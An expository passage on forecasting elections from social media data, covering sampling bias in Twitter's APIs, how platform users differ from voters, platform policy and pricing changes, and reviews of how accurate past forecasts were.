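
Attention can mislead a forecaster even when every account is real. In *Political Narratives in the 2024 Moldovan Presidential Election*, Piras, Rahmoun and Zheleva (2026) analyzed 52,696 posts from X, Facebook and Reddit between August 1 and October 25, 2024. The pro-European president, Maia Sandu, was seeking re-election against Alexandr Stoianoglo, whose backers included a party traditionally close to Russia. A language model labeled each post's stance and matched human labels more than 90 percent of the time on a test sample of 200.

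On X, about 46 percent of posts supported Europe or Sandu, opposed Russia or Stoianoglo, or did both. Posts with the opposite stances were rare. To study amplification, the researchers linked users when one retweeted another within an hour. The largest connected group had 5,501 users, and its most connected accounts included those of Sandu, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, and journalists covering Russia's war in Ukraine. A second network, which linked users who posted very similar messages within an hour of each other, was also mostly pro-European.

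Piras and colleagues warn that these patterns are not evidence of inauthentic coordination. Many people share the same news within an hour because it has just broken. A 60-second limit would have indicated organized activity more reliably, but it covered only a small fraction of the retweets.

They also estimated that retweeting someone with a pro-European stance made users about 22 percentage points more likely to express that stance in a later post. The method tries to correct for people's tendency to retweet those they already agree with, but it can do so only from the content of their posts. The largest effect, 52 points for pro-Russian posts, is very uncertain because it comes from just 21 posts by users who had retweeted someone with that stance.

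About three quarters of the posts on X were in English and only 7 percent in Romanian, Moldova's official language. Most of the people posting were probably foreigners who cared about the outcome but could not vote. On October 20, the day of the first round, Moldovans also voted in a referendum on joining the European Union. The pro-European side, which dominated the discussion on X, won with just over 50 percent of the vote.

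## How changes in platforms and samples alter the signal

The posts about Moldova reflected X's user base more than Moldova's population. A platform's signal depends on who uses it, which posts the company shares with researchers, and what the company counts. Any of these can change between elections or during a campaign, even if no voters change their minds, so a calibration fitted to earlier data may no longer be accurate.

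### Partial streams of tweets

For years most researchers collected tweets through Twitter's free streaming API. They gave it keywords, and it sent them matching tweets as people posted them. According to Twitter, the stream delivered every match unless the matches exceeded 1 percent of all tweets, in which case it delivered a sample. Twitter did not explain how it drew the sample. The complete feed, called the Firehose, cost more than most universities could pay.

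In *Is the Sample Good Enough?*, Morstatter, Pfeffer and colleagues (2013) compared Twitter's free stream with the Firehose, its full feed. For 28 days from December 14, 2011, they collected tweets about Syria from both, using the same keywords, accounts and map area. The Firehose returned 1,280,344 tweets and the free stream 528,592, or 41 percent as many. The free stream's daily coverage averaged 43.5 percent and fell on days when people tweeted more about Syria. Twitter capped the free stream at 1 percent of all tweets, but the cap doesn't explain the gap, since only about 46,000 tweets a day matched on a platform that carried hundreds of millions. A researcher with only the free stream could not have used the cap to work out how much was missing.

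Losing more than half of the tweets at random would barely change each party's share of mentions, because every party would lose about the same fraction. The researchers therefore compared the free stream with 100 random samples of the same size from the Firehose. The random samples ranked the ten most common hashtags well, while the free stream often misranked them and on some days came closer to reversing the order than to matching it. The free stream did about as well as the random samples on lists of several hundred hashtags, but a forecaster usually needs the order of the few most common names. The researchers studied a war and left elections to future work, so the size of the error could differ in a campaign.

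The free stream was less accurate for networks. On average, it identified only four of the ten users retweeted by the most others in a single day's network, and on the worst day it identified none. It found 53 of the top 100 on an average day and 73 when the researchers combined all 28 days. Forecasts based on centrality would therefore be safer with weeks of data than with only the final day's.

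Even if each day's sample is random, lower coverage on busy days distorts campaign totals. Suppose a stream delivers at most 10,000 tweets a day. On a quiet day people post 6,000 tweets about party A and 4,000 about party B, and the stream delivers them all. On the day of a debate they post 10,000 about A and 30,000 about B, and the stream delivers a quarter of each. Over the two days, tweets about A make up 42.5% of those delivered but 32% of those posted.

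| | Tweets about A | Tweets about B | A's mention share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posted over both days | 16,000 | 34,000 | 32.0 |
| Delivered over both days | 8,500 | 11,500 | 42.5 |

A researcher who knows the coverage can correct the debate day's counts by multiplying them by four. Twitter's stream sent messages reporting how many tweets it had withheld, and *Variation across Scales* (2020) used them to measure what was missing. The paper also found that sampling significantly altered network structure, which multiplying the counts cannot correct.

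A smaller sample of tweets keeps only the strongest links in a hashtag co-occurrence network, so the network looks sparser even if people use hashtags in exactly the same way. In the earlier illustration of Bovet's method, two hashtags would share about 10 tweets in a million by chance and needed about 29 to be linked. In a random tenth of the data, a pair that shared 29 tweets would share about 3, compared with about 1 expected by chance. Chance alone would produce 3 or more shared tweets 8 percent of the time, so the pair would lose its link. It would now need 10 shared tweets, which corresponds to about 100 in the full data.

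Twitter also offered a free feed of about 1 percent of all tweets, not filtered by keyword. *When is it Biased?* (2014) found that this feed looked like a random sample of the Firehose, while the keyword stream was sometimes biased. But the keyword stream can supply more tweets on a topic. If a topic makes up 10 percent of all tweets, filtering the 1 percent feed for it yields 0.1 percent of the Firehose, while the keyword stream yields ten times as much.

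*Tampering with Twitter's Sample API* (2018), by Jürgen Pfeffer, Katja Mayer and Fred Morstatter, showed that outsiders could also skew Twitter's 1 percent feed. The feed contained the tweets that reached Twitter's servers during a fixed 10-millisecond window in every second. Each tweet's ID included its arrival time, so a program could send a tweet, calculate the delay from its ID, and time the next one to land in the window.

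Shortly before the 2016 US election, researchers used 100 accounts to send 2,000 tweets with the hashtag #trump. Twitter's sample feed included 1,222 of them, enough to quadruple the hashtag's volume there. Anyone who treated the feed as a random 1 percent of tweets would have inferred about 122,000 extra tweets. The researchers had also filled their tweets with cheerful words, which raised the score for positive emotion about tenfold. BioMed Central's *Twitter's tampered samples* (2019) reports that timing a tweet well could raise its chance of selection from 1 to 80 percent, so that 125 tweets could look like 10,000.

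The sampling method can distort the data even without an attacker, because automated accounts that post at regular moments may land in the sampling window far too often or never. DiGrazia's study of House races counted only about 680 sampled tweets per race, so a few such accounts could have shifted a candidate's share. The earlier finding that the feed looked random still holds for the broad ranking of hashtags, but it doesn't show that a count based on a few hundred tweets is reliable.

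Researchers who collect tweets long afterward also miss some of them. Twitter later opened its full archive to academics, and *This Sample seems to be good enough!* (2022) tested it by collecting old tweets again and found that tweets users had deleted or made private were missing. Such losses can affect one political side more than the other. Twitter banned Trump's account from January 2021 to November 2022, so anyone who gathered the 2020 campaign's tweets from Twitter during those months would have found none of his.

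### Who uses the platform

Even perfect data on every tweet would describe Twitter users rather than voters. The British Election Study, a large academic survey, asks people how they voted and whether they use Twitter. Jonathan Mellon and Christopher Prosser used the survey to compare Twitter users with everyone else, and Number Cruncher's *We knew social media wasn't representative, but these numbers are incredible* reports the results for three votes.

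| Vote | Twitter users (%) | Everyone else (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 election: Labour / Conservative | 37 / 31 | 31 / 38 |
| 2016 referendum: Remain / Leave | 68 / 32 | 46 / 54 |
| 2017 election: Labour / Conservative | 54 / 27 | 39 / 45 |

Facebook users were closer to the population. They preferred Labour by 46 to 36 percent in 2017 and Remain by 54 to 46.

Twitter users' skew toward Labour grew between 2015 and 2017, so a correction based on the 2015 election would have failed in 2017. In 2015 Labour led by 6 points among Twitter users but lost the election by 6.5, so a forecaster might have learned to subtract 12.5 points from its Twitter lead. In 2017 Labour led by 27 points among users. Subtracting 12.5 would have predicted a Labour win by 14.5 points, but the Conservatives finished 2.4 points ahead.

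Prosser found that age and other demographic characteristics explained the gap in both years. Young people, who were numerous on Twitter, swung strongly to Labour. There was no sign that the platform had attracted left-wing people or driven others away. In principle, weighting users by age could have corrected the forecast in both years, while a fixed adjustment could not.

Mark Pack's *Political views of Twitter users do not match the wider population* makes the fair objection that a skewed group can still move in the same direction as the public. In Britain, both moved toward Labour, but its lead rose by 21 points among Twitter users while its deficit in the actual vote shrank by only about 4. A forecaster who read the direction correctly would still have needed to know how much to reduce the size of the swing.

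Weighting by age also has limits. The election study covers all Twitter users, but a forecaster mainly sees those who post. In a 2017 interview for the Oxford Internet Institute, the sociologist Grant Blank warned that tweets are even less representative than the platform's users. Older people who post about politics may differ from other older people, in which case weighting gives more influence to an unusual group.

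Suppose that young and old voters are equally numerous, and that candidate A has the support of 60 percent of the young and 40 percent of the old, or 50 percent overall. On the platform, 80 percent of those who post about the race are young, and 60 percent of them support A. Of the old people who post, 70 percent support A. The raw share is 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 70 = 62 percent. Weighting the two groups equally gives 65 percent, which is further from the true 50 percent. The *Literary Digest* poll had the same problem in 1936, when Landon's supporters were more likely to reply. Weighting can correct the share of each group in the sample, but not differences within a group between people who respond or post and those who don't.

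The forecaster also has to know each user's age, which platforms don't publish. Zhou and Makse's team estimated it from profile pictures, and Cerina had a language model infer it from posts. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 18 percent of Americans under 30 said they used X daily, compared with 4 percent of those aged 65 and over. Weighting by age would therefore mean counting each older user about four and a half times as much as a young one, so a few unusual older users could shift the estimate.

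### When one side leaves

*Americans' Social Media Use 2025* (Gottfried and Park, 2025) found that the partisan mix of X reversed in two years. In 2023, 26 percent of Democrats and 20 percent of Republicans said they used the platform, counting independents who lean toward each party. In 2025 the figures were 19 and 24 percent. If the two parties are equally large, the Democratic share of partisans on X fell from 57 to 44 percent. A forecaster who took this for a change in opinion would have seen a swing to the Republicans that came entirely from people joining and leaving the platform.

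These percentages carry sampling error of a few points, and people who say they use X may never post. But the reversal is larger than the likely error. A plausible cause is that Elon Musk bought the company in 2022 and relaxed some of its content rules. The Pew Research Center found that Republicans view the site far more positively than Democrats do. Axios' *Social media users flee X, flock to TikTok and Reddit* (2025) reports that fewer Americans use X than in 2021, but this longer comparison is less certain because Pew did its surveys by telephone until 2021 and mostly online and by mail afterward, which can change the answers.

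Some of those who left X joined Bluesky, which grew from about 13 million registered accounts in late October 2024 to more than 20 million a month later, after Trump's victory. But only 4 percent of American adults used Bluesky in 2025, compared with 21 percent for X. Combining the two platforms would recover some of the missing Democrats, but it would double-count people with accounts on both. Users in the hand-checked Bluesky posts from 2024 strongly opposed Trump, so using Bluesky alone would skew the sample heavily in the other direction.

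An invented example shows how departures can reverse a forecast. During an earlier campaign, a researcher finds 600 users who support candidate A and 400 who support B, while polls put A at 52 percent. Comparing several weeks of polls and posts gives this calibration:

A's predicted vote share = 0.5 × A's share of users + 22

If 60 percent of the platform's users support A, the forecast gives A 0.5 × 60 + 22 = 52 percent of the vote. Before the next election, a fifth of A's supporters leave the platform. No voter has switched sides, and the polls would still show 52 percent.

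| | A's users | B's users | A's share of users (%) | Forecast for A (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When calibrated | 600 | 400 | 60.0 | 52.0 |
| A fifth of A's users leave | 480 | 400 | 54.5 | 49.3 |
| 55 of A's users switch to B | 545 | 455 | 54.5 | 49.3 |

The forecast flips from a win for A to a narrow loss. It would be the same if nobody left and 55 of A's users switched to B, because the formula uses only the share. But departures reduce the number of active users from 1,000 to 880, and B gains nobody. A forecaster who records the number of users on each side, not just the ratio, can see that something other than persuasion may be happening.

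The warning is ambiguous, because A's supporters might also have stayed on the platform and posted less, as Clinton's did on some days in 2016. A researcher could find out whether the missing users left or just posted less by checking for their posts on other subjects, but only if the researcher had saved their account IDs and can still afford to look them up.

The effect of a change in the sample also depends on the calibration. Bovet's formula for 2016 multiplied Clinton's share of users by 0.185, so a fall from 60 to 54.5 percent would have lowered her estimated poll share by only about 1 point. Such a small multiplier limits the error from changes in the sample, but it also makes the forecast respond less to real changes in support. The most reliable fix is to refit the formula on new polls, which makes the forecast depend on polls again.

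A forecaster who knows how each user voted last time can also weight by past vote, counting Democrats who remain on X more heavily to make up for those who left. This assumes that the ones who stayed resemble the ones who left. Democrats who quit over Musk's politics are probably more committed to the party than those who stayed, so the correction would tend to understate the party's enthusiasm and possibly its vote.

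### Changes in follower counts, likes and ranking

A platform can also change the numbers it displays. On July 11, 2018, Twitter announced that it would stop including locked accounts, which it had frozen after suspicious changes in their behavior, in follower counts. The company predicted that most people would lose four followers or fewer and large accounts many more, according to Vanian's *You May Notice a Drop In Twitter Followers. Here’s Why* (2018). The combined follower count of all accounts was expected to fall by about 6 percent, according to WHYY's *Twitter is removing millions of fake followers from users’ lists* (2018).

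If a platform removed 6 percent of every candidate's followers, each candidate's share of followers would stay the same, but measures of follower growth would be distorted. A candidate with a million followers who gains 1,000 a day would lose 60,000 at once, or two months of growth, and would appear to be losing supporters in the middle of the campaign.

The size of the cut varied between accounts. In early figures reported by SiliconANGLE (2018), Trump had lost about 100,000 followers and Barack Obama about 400,000. Trump had more than 50 million followers at the time, so the average loss of 6 percent would have been over 3 million. Either the early count was incomplete or locked accounts were much rarer among his followers than elsewhere.

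For a single snapshot, the new counts were better than the old ones. Wang and colleagues' 2016 weighting gave full weight to accounts that followed only one candidate, and many locked accounts may have done so. But their counts came from before the change, so a forecaster who compared them with counts from 2020 would mix real gains and losses with the effect of the new rule. Applying a formula fitted to the old counts to the new ones causes the same problem. The only way to avoid it fully is to compare candidates on the same date or to restart the series after the change.

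In June 2024 X hid users' likes from other people. The total number of likes on a post is still visible, but only its author can see who liked it. Researchers can no longer place users on a political scale by what they like, or check whether a candidate's likes come from voters, foreigners or newly created accounts. The change may also have affected the totals, since people may like a controversial politician's posts more readily when their friends can't see it. A rise in likes after June 2024 is therefore weak evidence of a rise in support.

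Changes in ranking are harder to date because companies adjust their feeds often and explain little. When X published part of its ranking code in March 2023, the code gave extra weight to posts from paying subscribers. If subscribers lean to one side, more people see that side's posts, and its retweets and replies increase without any change in the number of supporters. *Patterns, Models, and Challenges in Online Social Media* (Di Marco, Bonetti and colleagues, 2025) describes a possible feedback loop in which posts that attract reactions become more visible and then attract more. The paper presents this as a possibility because researchers seldom have access to the systems that rank posts.

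How much a change in a platform's ranking of posts distorts a forecast depends on what the forecaster counts. *A Guide to Using Social Media as a Geospatial Lens* (Li, 2026) warns that reposts can bias estimates of how common an opinion is, and that researchers must decide whether to treat a repost as evidence of an opinion or only of its spread. If a new ranking doubles the reposts of one candidate's messages, a count that includes reposts will rise sharply. A count of the people who wrote their own posts about the candidate will change less, though it may still rise as more people see and answer the messages.

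Slang changes from one campaign to the next, so an unchanged keyword list can also catch a different fraction of the conversation in each election. Narrow keywords miss slang, abbreviations and indirect references, while broad ones bring in unrelated posts, as "Greens" did in Britain. Li suggests starting with a broad search and having a language model discard irrelevant posts. This makes broader searches practical, but someone still has to choose the original words.

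### Prices and permission

Until 2023, a student with a computer could repeat most of the Twitter studies described so far. That year Twitter (now X) ended free access to its data, including its academic program. According to heise online's *Usage-based instead of flat rate*, a basic plan cost 100 dollars a month at first and 200 later, and a plan for larger users cost 5,000. When users of the basic plan reached their limit, X cut them off for the rest of the month.

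In February 2026, X began charging API users for each post. Roboin's *X shifts API to Pay-Per-Use; free plan effectively discontinued* (2026) reports that only "for-good public utility apps" kept free access. Existing customers could initially keep their monthly plans, but X ended the cheaper plan after June 1 and the $5,000 plan after September 1, according to Blotato, which makes social media software.

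In March, X charged half a cent per post and one cent per user profile, according to TweetScout's *What the X (Twitter) API Actually Costs in 2026* (2026). Xpoz (2026) reports that these prices had not changed by October, and that X had raised the monthly limit from 2 million to 3 million posts. Both companies sell competing access and benefit if X looks expensive, but their prices agree. The table applies these prices to the data in four earlier studies.

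| Study | Posts | Cost (dollars) | Months needed at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany 2009 (Tumasjan and colleagues) | 104,003 | 520 | 1 |
| Britain 2015 (Burnap and colleagues) | 13.9 million | 69,500 | 5 |
| Argentina 2019 (Zhou, Makse and colleagues) | 110 million | 550,000 | 37 |
| United States 2016 (Bovet and colleagues) | 171 million | 855,000 | 57 |

Larger volumes and commercial use both require an individual contract, according to Duong (2026) in *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model*. A polling firm that sells its forecasts would presumably count as a commercial user.

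The new prices affect some methods much more than others. A forecaster who only wants a mention share can buy 10,000 posts for 50 dollars. If the posts are a random sample, the margin of error is about 1 point, or somewhat more because some users post repeatedly. That is small compared with the errors of mention counts. Methods that need a dense network or each user's complete history don't work with such a sample. Mention share is therefore the cheapest signal to collect, but it has the worst record. A researcher who wants to repeat the 2016 hashtag study on a new election needs a large grant or a contract with X.

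Billing can also leave gaps in the data. Customers pay in advance, and requests fail when the money runs out, according to X's *How billing works*. A forecaster with a fixed budget will use it up fastest on the days when people post most, such as a debate night. Unless someone adds credit in time, the series will be missing data from busy days, which Twitter's free stream also covered badly in 2011.

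Data from other platforms costs less than Twitter's, and Bluesky's posts are free to collect, which makes it attractive to researchers. But Bluesky has few users, and most of them are on the same side politically. A method calibrated on Twitter in 2016 would have to be recalibrated from scratch for Bluesky.

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to give qualified researchers access to public data without undue delay. Since October 29, 2025, researchers approved by a national regulator can also request non-public data, such as figures on what the ranking system showed to users. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X 120 million euros, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

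These rights cover research into "systemic risks" in the EU, which include harm to elections. A team studying fake accounts in a Romanian campaign should qualify, but one that only wants to predict vote shares may not. The law also doesn't change what a pollster in Ohio or Buenos Aires pays for data, and smaller platforms have no such duty. Still, non-public data could show things outsiders can't determine, such as when a ranking change took effect or how many people in each country saw a candidate's posts.

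### Two Spanish campaigns, six months apart

Some features of online campaigns are stable. Spain provided an unusually clean comparison because it held a general election on December 20, 2015, and voted again on June 26, 2016, after no party could form a government. In *Recurrent patterns of user behavior in different electoral campaigns*, Martin-Gutierrez, Losada and Benito (2018) collected tweets with neutral keywords, such as the date of each vote. They concentrated on the 15 days of the official campaign, the day of silence before the vote, election day and the day after, which gave them 1,793,145 tweets for 2015 and 1,755,438 for 2016.

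When the 2015 and 2016 campaigns are lined up by election day, the number of tweets on each day in one explains 99 percent of the variation in the other. That figure depends heavily on election day itself, which accounted for 36 percent of the tweets in 2015 and 32 percent in 2016, because a single huge value can make two series look almost identical. Without election day the figure is 84 percent, which is still high. The calendar accounts for part of the match, since both official campaigns lasted 15 days and the main debates took place 13 days before each vote.

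The networks changed even less. The average user in the mention network mentioned 3.85 others in 2015 and 3.91 in 2016. In both years a few accounts received an enormous number of mentions and most received almost none, and the exponent that describes this inequality changed by only about 1 percent. Politicians almost never retweeted members of other parties in either campaign. Data on the 2011 election gave similar values.

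The relationship between daily tweets and users was less stable. The number of tweets grew in proportion to the number of users raised to the power of 1.20 in the 2015 campaign and 1.04 in the 2016 campaign. When the number of users doubled, the number of tweets therefore rose by a factor of about 2.3 in the first campaign and 2.1 in the second. The uncertainty ranges of the two estimates overlap slightly, but the difference suggests that a formula for converting tweets into users may need adjusting after only six months.

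The researchers did not try to predict the results, and their findings give forecasters little reason to do so. The shape of the conversation stayed the same between the 2015 and 2016 elections, but the governing People's Party gained about 700,000 votes. The left-wing Podemos and the smaller United Left won about 6.1 million votes between them when they ran separately in 2015. As an alliance in 2016 they won about 5.1 million, although pollsters had expected them to overtake the Socialists.

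The alliance was visible on Twitter. Accounts from the two parties exchanged many more messages in 2016 than in 2015, and a statistical test of how much each party kept to itself detected the change. But the parties lost a million votes even as their politicians interacted more. A forecaster who took the increased contact as a sign of strength would have overestimated their vote, as the pollsters did.

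The researchers suggest using stable patterns to detect unusual activity. If interest always jumps on debate days and falls on the day of silence, an unexpected jump on an ordinary day stands out. The patterns would also help forecasters choose which dates to include, because a period that includes election day contains mostly reactions to the vote and its result. The choice of dates affected the German mention counts.

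It is unclear how long the patterns last. Both Spanish datasets predate the purge of locked accounts, the end of free data access, the hiding of likes and the partisan reversal on X. Repeating the comparison with a recent Spanish election would show which patterns come from how people talk about politics and which were specific to Twitter in 2015 and 2016. Collecting 1.8 million posts for one campaign would cost about $9,000 at current prices.

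## What reviews of many studies found

A method that matches the result of one election may have succeeded because of that year's platform, sample or list of parties. Several researchers have therefore compared results across many elections to see how often forecasts from social media beat a coin toss, the previous result or the polls.

In an early comparison in 2011, Metaxas, Mustafaraj and Gayo-Avello used six US Senate races from 2010 to test two methods that other teams had presented as promising. One method counts the tweets that name each candidate, and the other scores tweets with a fixed list of positive and negative words. For each race they used about a week of tweets from just before the vote. The table gives the mean absolute errors that Gayo-Avello lists in his 2013 survey.

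| Race | Tweet count: error (points) | Right winner? | Word list: error (points) | Right winner? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts | 6.3 | No | 1.2 | Yes |
| Colorado | 24.6 | No | 12.4 | Yes |
| Nevada | 2.1 | Yes | 4.7 | No |
| California | 3.8 | Yes | 6.3 | No |
| Kentucky | 39.6 | Yes | 1.2 | Yes |
| Delaware | 26.5 | No | 19.8 | No |

The tweet count and the word list each picked three of the six winners. They disagreed in four races, and each was right in two of those. Picking the party that already held the seat would have been right in every race except Massachusetts. The word list did have a smaller average error (7.6 points) than the tweet count (17.1) or repeating the previous result (8.9).

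The team also found that methods based on word lists can misclassify propaganda as support. Such propaganda circulated in Massachusetts, where a Republican group used fake accounts to send attacks on the Democrat, Martha Coakley, to selected users, hoping they would retweet the attacks.

### Why the published record looks too good

Gayo-Avello surveyed ten papers and counted 16 attempts to predict an election, about half of them successful. In most of these elections only two competitors could win, so tossing a coin would have done about as well. He argues that even this record overstates how well the predictions worked.

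All ten papers appeared after the elections they describe, so any match between forecast and result may come from fitting the method to a known outcome. The reviewer thinks the only way to remove that doubt is to publish the forecast before the vote.

Researchers also publish successes more readily than failures, which is known as the file-drawer effect. Suppose 100 teams each try a method that is no better than a coin toss, and 50 succeed. If 40 of the successes and 10 of the failures reach a journal, the method will appear to work four times in five. Readers will then expect it to work, and anyone who finds otherwise will have to explain why. Gayo-Avello's own survey probably suffers less from this bias than most, because half of its 16 attempts, counting each Senate race once, come from papers by critics, including two that he wrote or co-wrote.

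He also separates elections from other things researchers had predicted with online data, such as flu cases, film revenues and presidential approval. Those studies compare two curves over time, and a model of a curve can be useful even if it is only roughly accurate. An election is a single event. A Twitter curve that always overstates one candidate's support by 4 points can correlate perfectly with the polls and still predict the wrong winner.

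The correlation between tweets and polls can depend on the dates studied. In 2010 O'Connor and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.73 between the tone of tweets about Barack Obama and his approval ratings. According to Phillips and colleagues, another team repeated the analysis for slightly different dates and found a correlation of 0.22. In the 2010 study, the tone of tweets predicted the next month's consumer confidence with a correlation of 0.78, compared with 0.80 for earlier survey figures and 0.81 for both together. O'Connor's team found no significant correlation between the tone of tweets and polls on the 2008 election.

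Gayo-Avello's most useful test compares each method's error with the error from repeating the previous result.

| Election | Previous result repeated (points) | Tweet counts (points) | Sentiment (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| US president 2008, selected states | 5.9 | 15.9 | 13.1 |
| Germany 2009 | 3.8 | 1.7 | |
| Six US Senate races 2010 | 8.9 | 17.1 | 7.6 |
| Ireland 2011 | 6.3 | 5.6 | 3.7 |
| Singapore 2011 | 3.4 | 5.2 | |
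| Dutch Senate 2011 | 2.4 | 0.9 to 1.3 | 2.0 |
| French presidential runoff 2012 | 4.7 | | 3.3 |
| French legislative election 2012 | 4.7 | | 2.4 |

Tweet counts beat the baseline in three elections out of six, and sentiment beat it in five. Sentiment did better than Gayo-Avello's overall verdict suggests, but the Irish researchers trained their program with polling data and the Dutch researchers used polls to correct theirs. The French results are the strongest, because Ceron and colleagues trained their program on hand-labeled tweets and did not correct it with polls. Even so, the polls for the legislative election missed by 1.2 points on average, half as much as the tweets.

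The errors of crude word lists don't always cancel out in a large sample, though researchers who use the lists often argue that they do. Gayo-Avello tested a word list on Americans who announced their vote on election day in 2008 with the hashtag #twitvote, about 86 percent of whom had voted for Obama. Of the users the list labeled as Obama supporters, 88.8 percent had voted for him. Of those it labeled as supporters of John McCain, only 17.7 percent had voted for McCain. Random guessing in proportion to the actual votes would have been right about 86 and 14 percent of the time, so the list added 3 or 4 points for each candidate. Its errors didn't cancel out because they were far more common among the users it labeled as McCain supporters. Counting mentions did worse than random guessing for both candidates.

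He also tried correcting the 2008 sample for age. By matching users' names and counties with public records, he found the ages of about 2,500 people, then weighted them by each age group's turnout in 2004. The error fell from 13.1 to 11.6 points, still about twice the baseline's.

### One method, several countries

In a broader review, Phillips and colleagues searched two computing databases and the proceedings of 14 conferences for work published since 2010. They screened 958 abstracts and kept 106 studies that used social media to predict something offline and reported numerical results. Their table on politics has 13 studies. Forecasts based on counting tweets were off by 1.65 points in Germany, 4.5 in India and 5.2 in Singapore. They conclude that forecasters can predict elections from social media, but less accurately than from polls. They also warn that they could not assess unpublished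 failures.

The choice of platform can matter as much as the choice of country. A study of the 2012 Republican presidential primaries had an error of 1.6 points with Facebook, 1.7 with blogs, 5.3 with Twitter and 10.4 with YouTube. Phillips and colleagues doubt that this ranking would hold elsewhere, because the study had so few results to compare with.

They explain the uneven record by saying that social media predicts best what its users already know. One research group used tweets to predict when soccer matches would take place, up to six days ahead and to within eight hours, because fans post about the games they plan to attend. Fans don't know who will win, and when another group tried to predict the winners of early matches at the 2014 World Cup from tweets, it did no better than chance. Elections fall in between, because voters may know their own choice but know little about people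 outside their circle, and most people never post about politics.

### Whether better methods exist

The main reply to Gayo-Avello is that he judged the field by its crudest methods. He partly agreed, and urged researchers to replace word lists with modern sentiment analysis. *Social Media and Electoral Predictions* (Skoric, Liu and Jaidka, 2019) tested the idea by searching 11 databases and collecting 310 estimates from 45 studies of election results. *Electoral and Public Opinion Forecasts with Social Media Data* (Skoric, Liu and Jaidka, 2020) extended the analysis to 74 studies, including some that predicted polls. In both, the social media estimates were on average less accurate than traditional surveys.

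The table gives the averages from *Electoral and Public Opinion Forecasts with Social Media Data*. *Structure* covers network measures such as PageRank, but also simple counts of mentions, likes and followers. R² is the share of the variation in results that the estimates explain.

| Method | Average error (points) | Number of estimates | Average R² | Number of estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word lists | 6.4 | 30 | 0.69 | 14 |
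| Machine-learned sentiment | 3.6 | 74 | 0.41 | 51 |
| Structure | 5.0 | 103 | 0.62 | 114 |
| Word lists and structure | 4.8 | 5 | 0.61 | 22 |
| Machine-learned sentiment and structure | 2.1 | 20 | 0.82 | 4 |

Programs that learn from labeled examples had much smaller errors than word lists, and adding structural data reduced the error further. Skoric and colleagues suggest that text shows what people think, while structural data shows how far their views spread.

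Machine-learned sentiment's advantage over word lists looks solid, but the gain from adding structure is less certain. The paper lists a "standard deviation" for each average. For word lists, machine-learned sentiment and structure, these are at least six times smaller than in the 2019 version, so they are probably standard errors, which measure how far an average is likely to be off by chance. If so, machine learning beats word lists by about three standard errors, while adding structure to it gains only 1.4, which could easily be luck. The two measures of accuracy also give conflicting results, since machine-learned sentiment has the smallest error of any single method but explains the least variation.

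A bigger problem is that the methods' averages come from different elections. An election with a dozen tiny parties produces a small average error whatever the method, so a method can look accurate just because researchers tested it on an election like that. A fairer comparison would test every method on the same election.

### Three methods in Malaysia, India and Pakistan

Jaidka and colleagues made such a comparison in *Predicting elections from social media*, using about 3.4 million tweets from Malaysia's 2013 election, India's in 2014 and Pakistan's in 2013. The tweets ran from the day candidates were nominated until the vote. They calculated each party's share of mentions, of sentiment and of several network measures. Some versions counted users instead of tweets or gave more weight to recent tweets. The network measures used only positive tweets, so these measures already combined the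 text of tweets with network structure. The table shows the smallest error that each approach achieved.

| Approach | Malaysia (points) | India (points) | Pakistan (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions | 1.63 | 1.35 | 5.55 |
| Sentiment | 2.01 | 1.71 | 3.44 |
| Network measures on positive tweets | 2.96 | 1.51 | 5.39 |

Machine-learned sentiment had the smallest error only in Pakistan, although Jaidka and colleagues call it the most accurate predictor overall. Counting mentions did best in Malaysia, and counting the users who mentioned each party, weighted toward recent days, did best in India. Combining text and structure did not do best in any of the three countries, which weakens the evidence for it from the pooled averages.

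In Pakistan, almost two thirds of the tweets mentioned the PTI, the party of the former cricketer Imran Khan, which campaigned heavily on Twitter but won a far smaller share of the vote. Leaving it out would have cut the error to about 3.5 points, much as leaving out the Pirate Party had reduced the error in Germany. Sentiment analysis probably did better because its most accurate version subtracted hostile tweets. But the program was trained partly on tweets about Ireland's 2011 election and articles in the *New York Times*, so it may often have misclassified tweets about Pakistani politics.

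Giving more weight to recent tweets reduced the error of all 12 mention and sentiment models in India. In Pakistan, it reduced the error of six models and increased the error of the other six, so the improvement was not reliable across elections.

The researchers also compared their best model with polls and with the previous election. The errors in this comparison differ from the ones above because they use broader groups of parties in India and Malaysia.

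| Forecast | Malaysia (points) | India (points) | Pakistan (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best Twitter model | 1.96 | 4.31 | 3.44 |
| Previous result repeated | 0.73 | 3.54 | 6.26 |
| Polls | 7.25 | 9.0 to 11.5 | 2.1 to 3.9 |

The Twitter model did not beat both the previous election's result and the best poll in any of the three countries. It easily beat the polls in India, but three of the four Indian polls dated from December or January, months before voting began in April. The Malaysian poll asked only which of two groups should govern. The previous results are also imperfect baselines, because some Indian parties were new and some Pakistani parties had boycotted the earlier election.

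The Twitter figures are also the best of many. The paper reports 28 models each for India and Pakistan, and Jaidka and colleagues disclose that they left out some others because of their high errors. The study is still some of the better evidence that tweets can help where polls are scarce or poor, since in India and Pakistan the best model came within 4.5 points without using any polls. But nobody knew before the vote which model would be best.

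### Adding social media to polls

*A Systematic Review of Predicting Elections Based on Social Media Data* (Brito, Filho and Adeodato, 2021) examined 83 studies published between 2008 and 2019. According to its abstract, the most common approach, which uses volume and sentiment on Twitter, had low success, and regression models trained on traditional polls did better.

Such models use polls to decide how much weight to give each signal. For the 2012 Republican primaries, Shi and colleagues fitted the numbers of tweets, retweets and followers to the first 90 percent of a series of polls, then predicted the last 10 percent. Gayo-Avello's survey notes that simple counting and word lists gave much worse results on the same tweets. It also describes a model by Lampos and colleagues, trained on voting-intention polls, that outperformed forecasts based on the polls alone. Phillips and colleagues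 report that a team in Portugal tracked opinion of five politicians from 2011 to 2014 with an average error of 0.63 points, doing better than repeating the last published poll.

All three studies predicted polls, so a model that matched the polls closely would reproduce any error they share. A model trained on polls can also add no information beyond them. In the 2016 US race, a time-series model that used only polls predicted the polling average better than the Twitter trend did.

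Fewer studies have tested whether social media adds to what past elections show. MacWilliams (2015) did this for US congressional races, using Facebook's count of people who liked, shared or commented on a candidate's page. Skoric and colleagues report that adding this count improved a model based only on incumbency and the district's usual party leaning. This is the right comparison for a forecaster, but the improvement may not last. Huberty's algorithm also beat incumbency in 2010, then lost its advantage in 2012.

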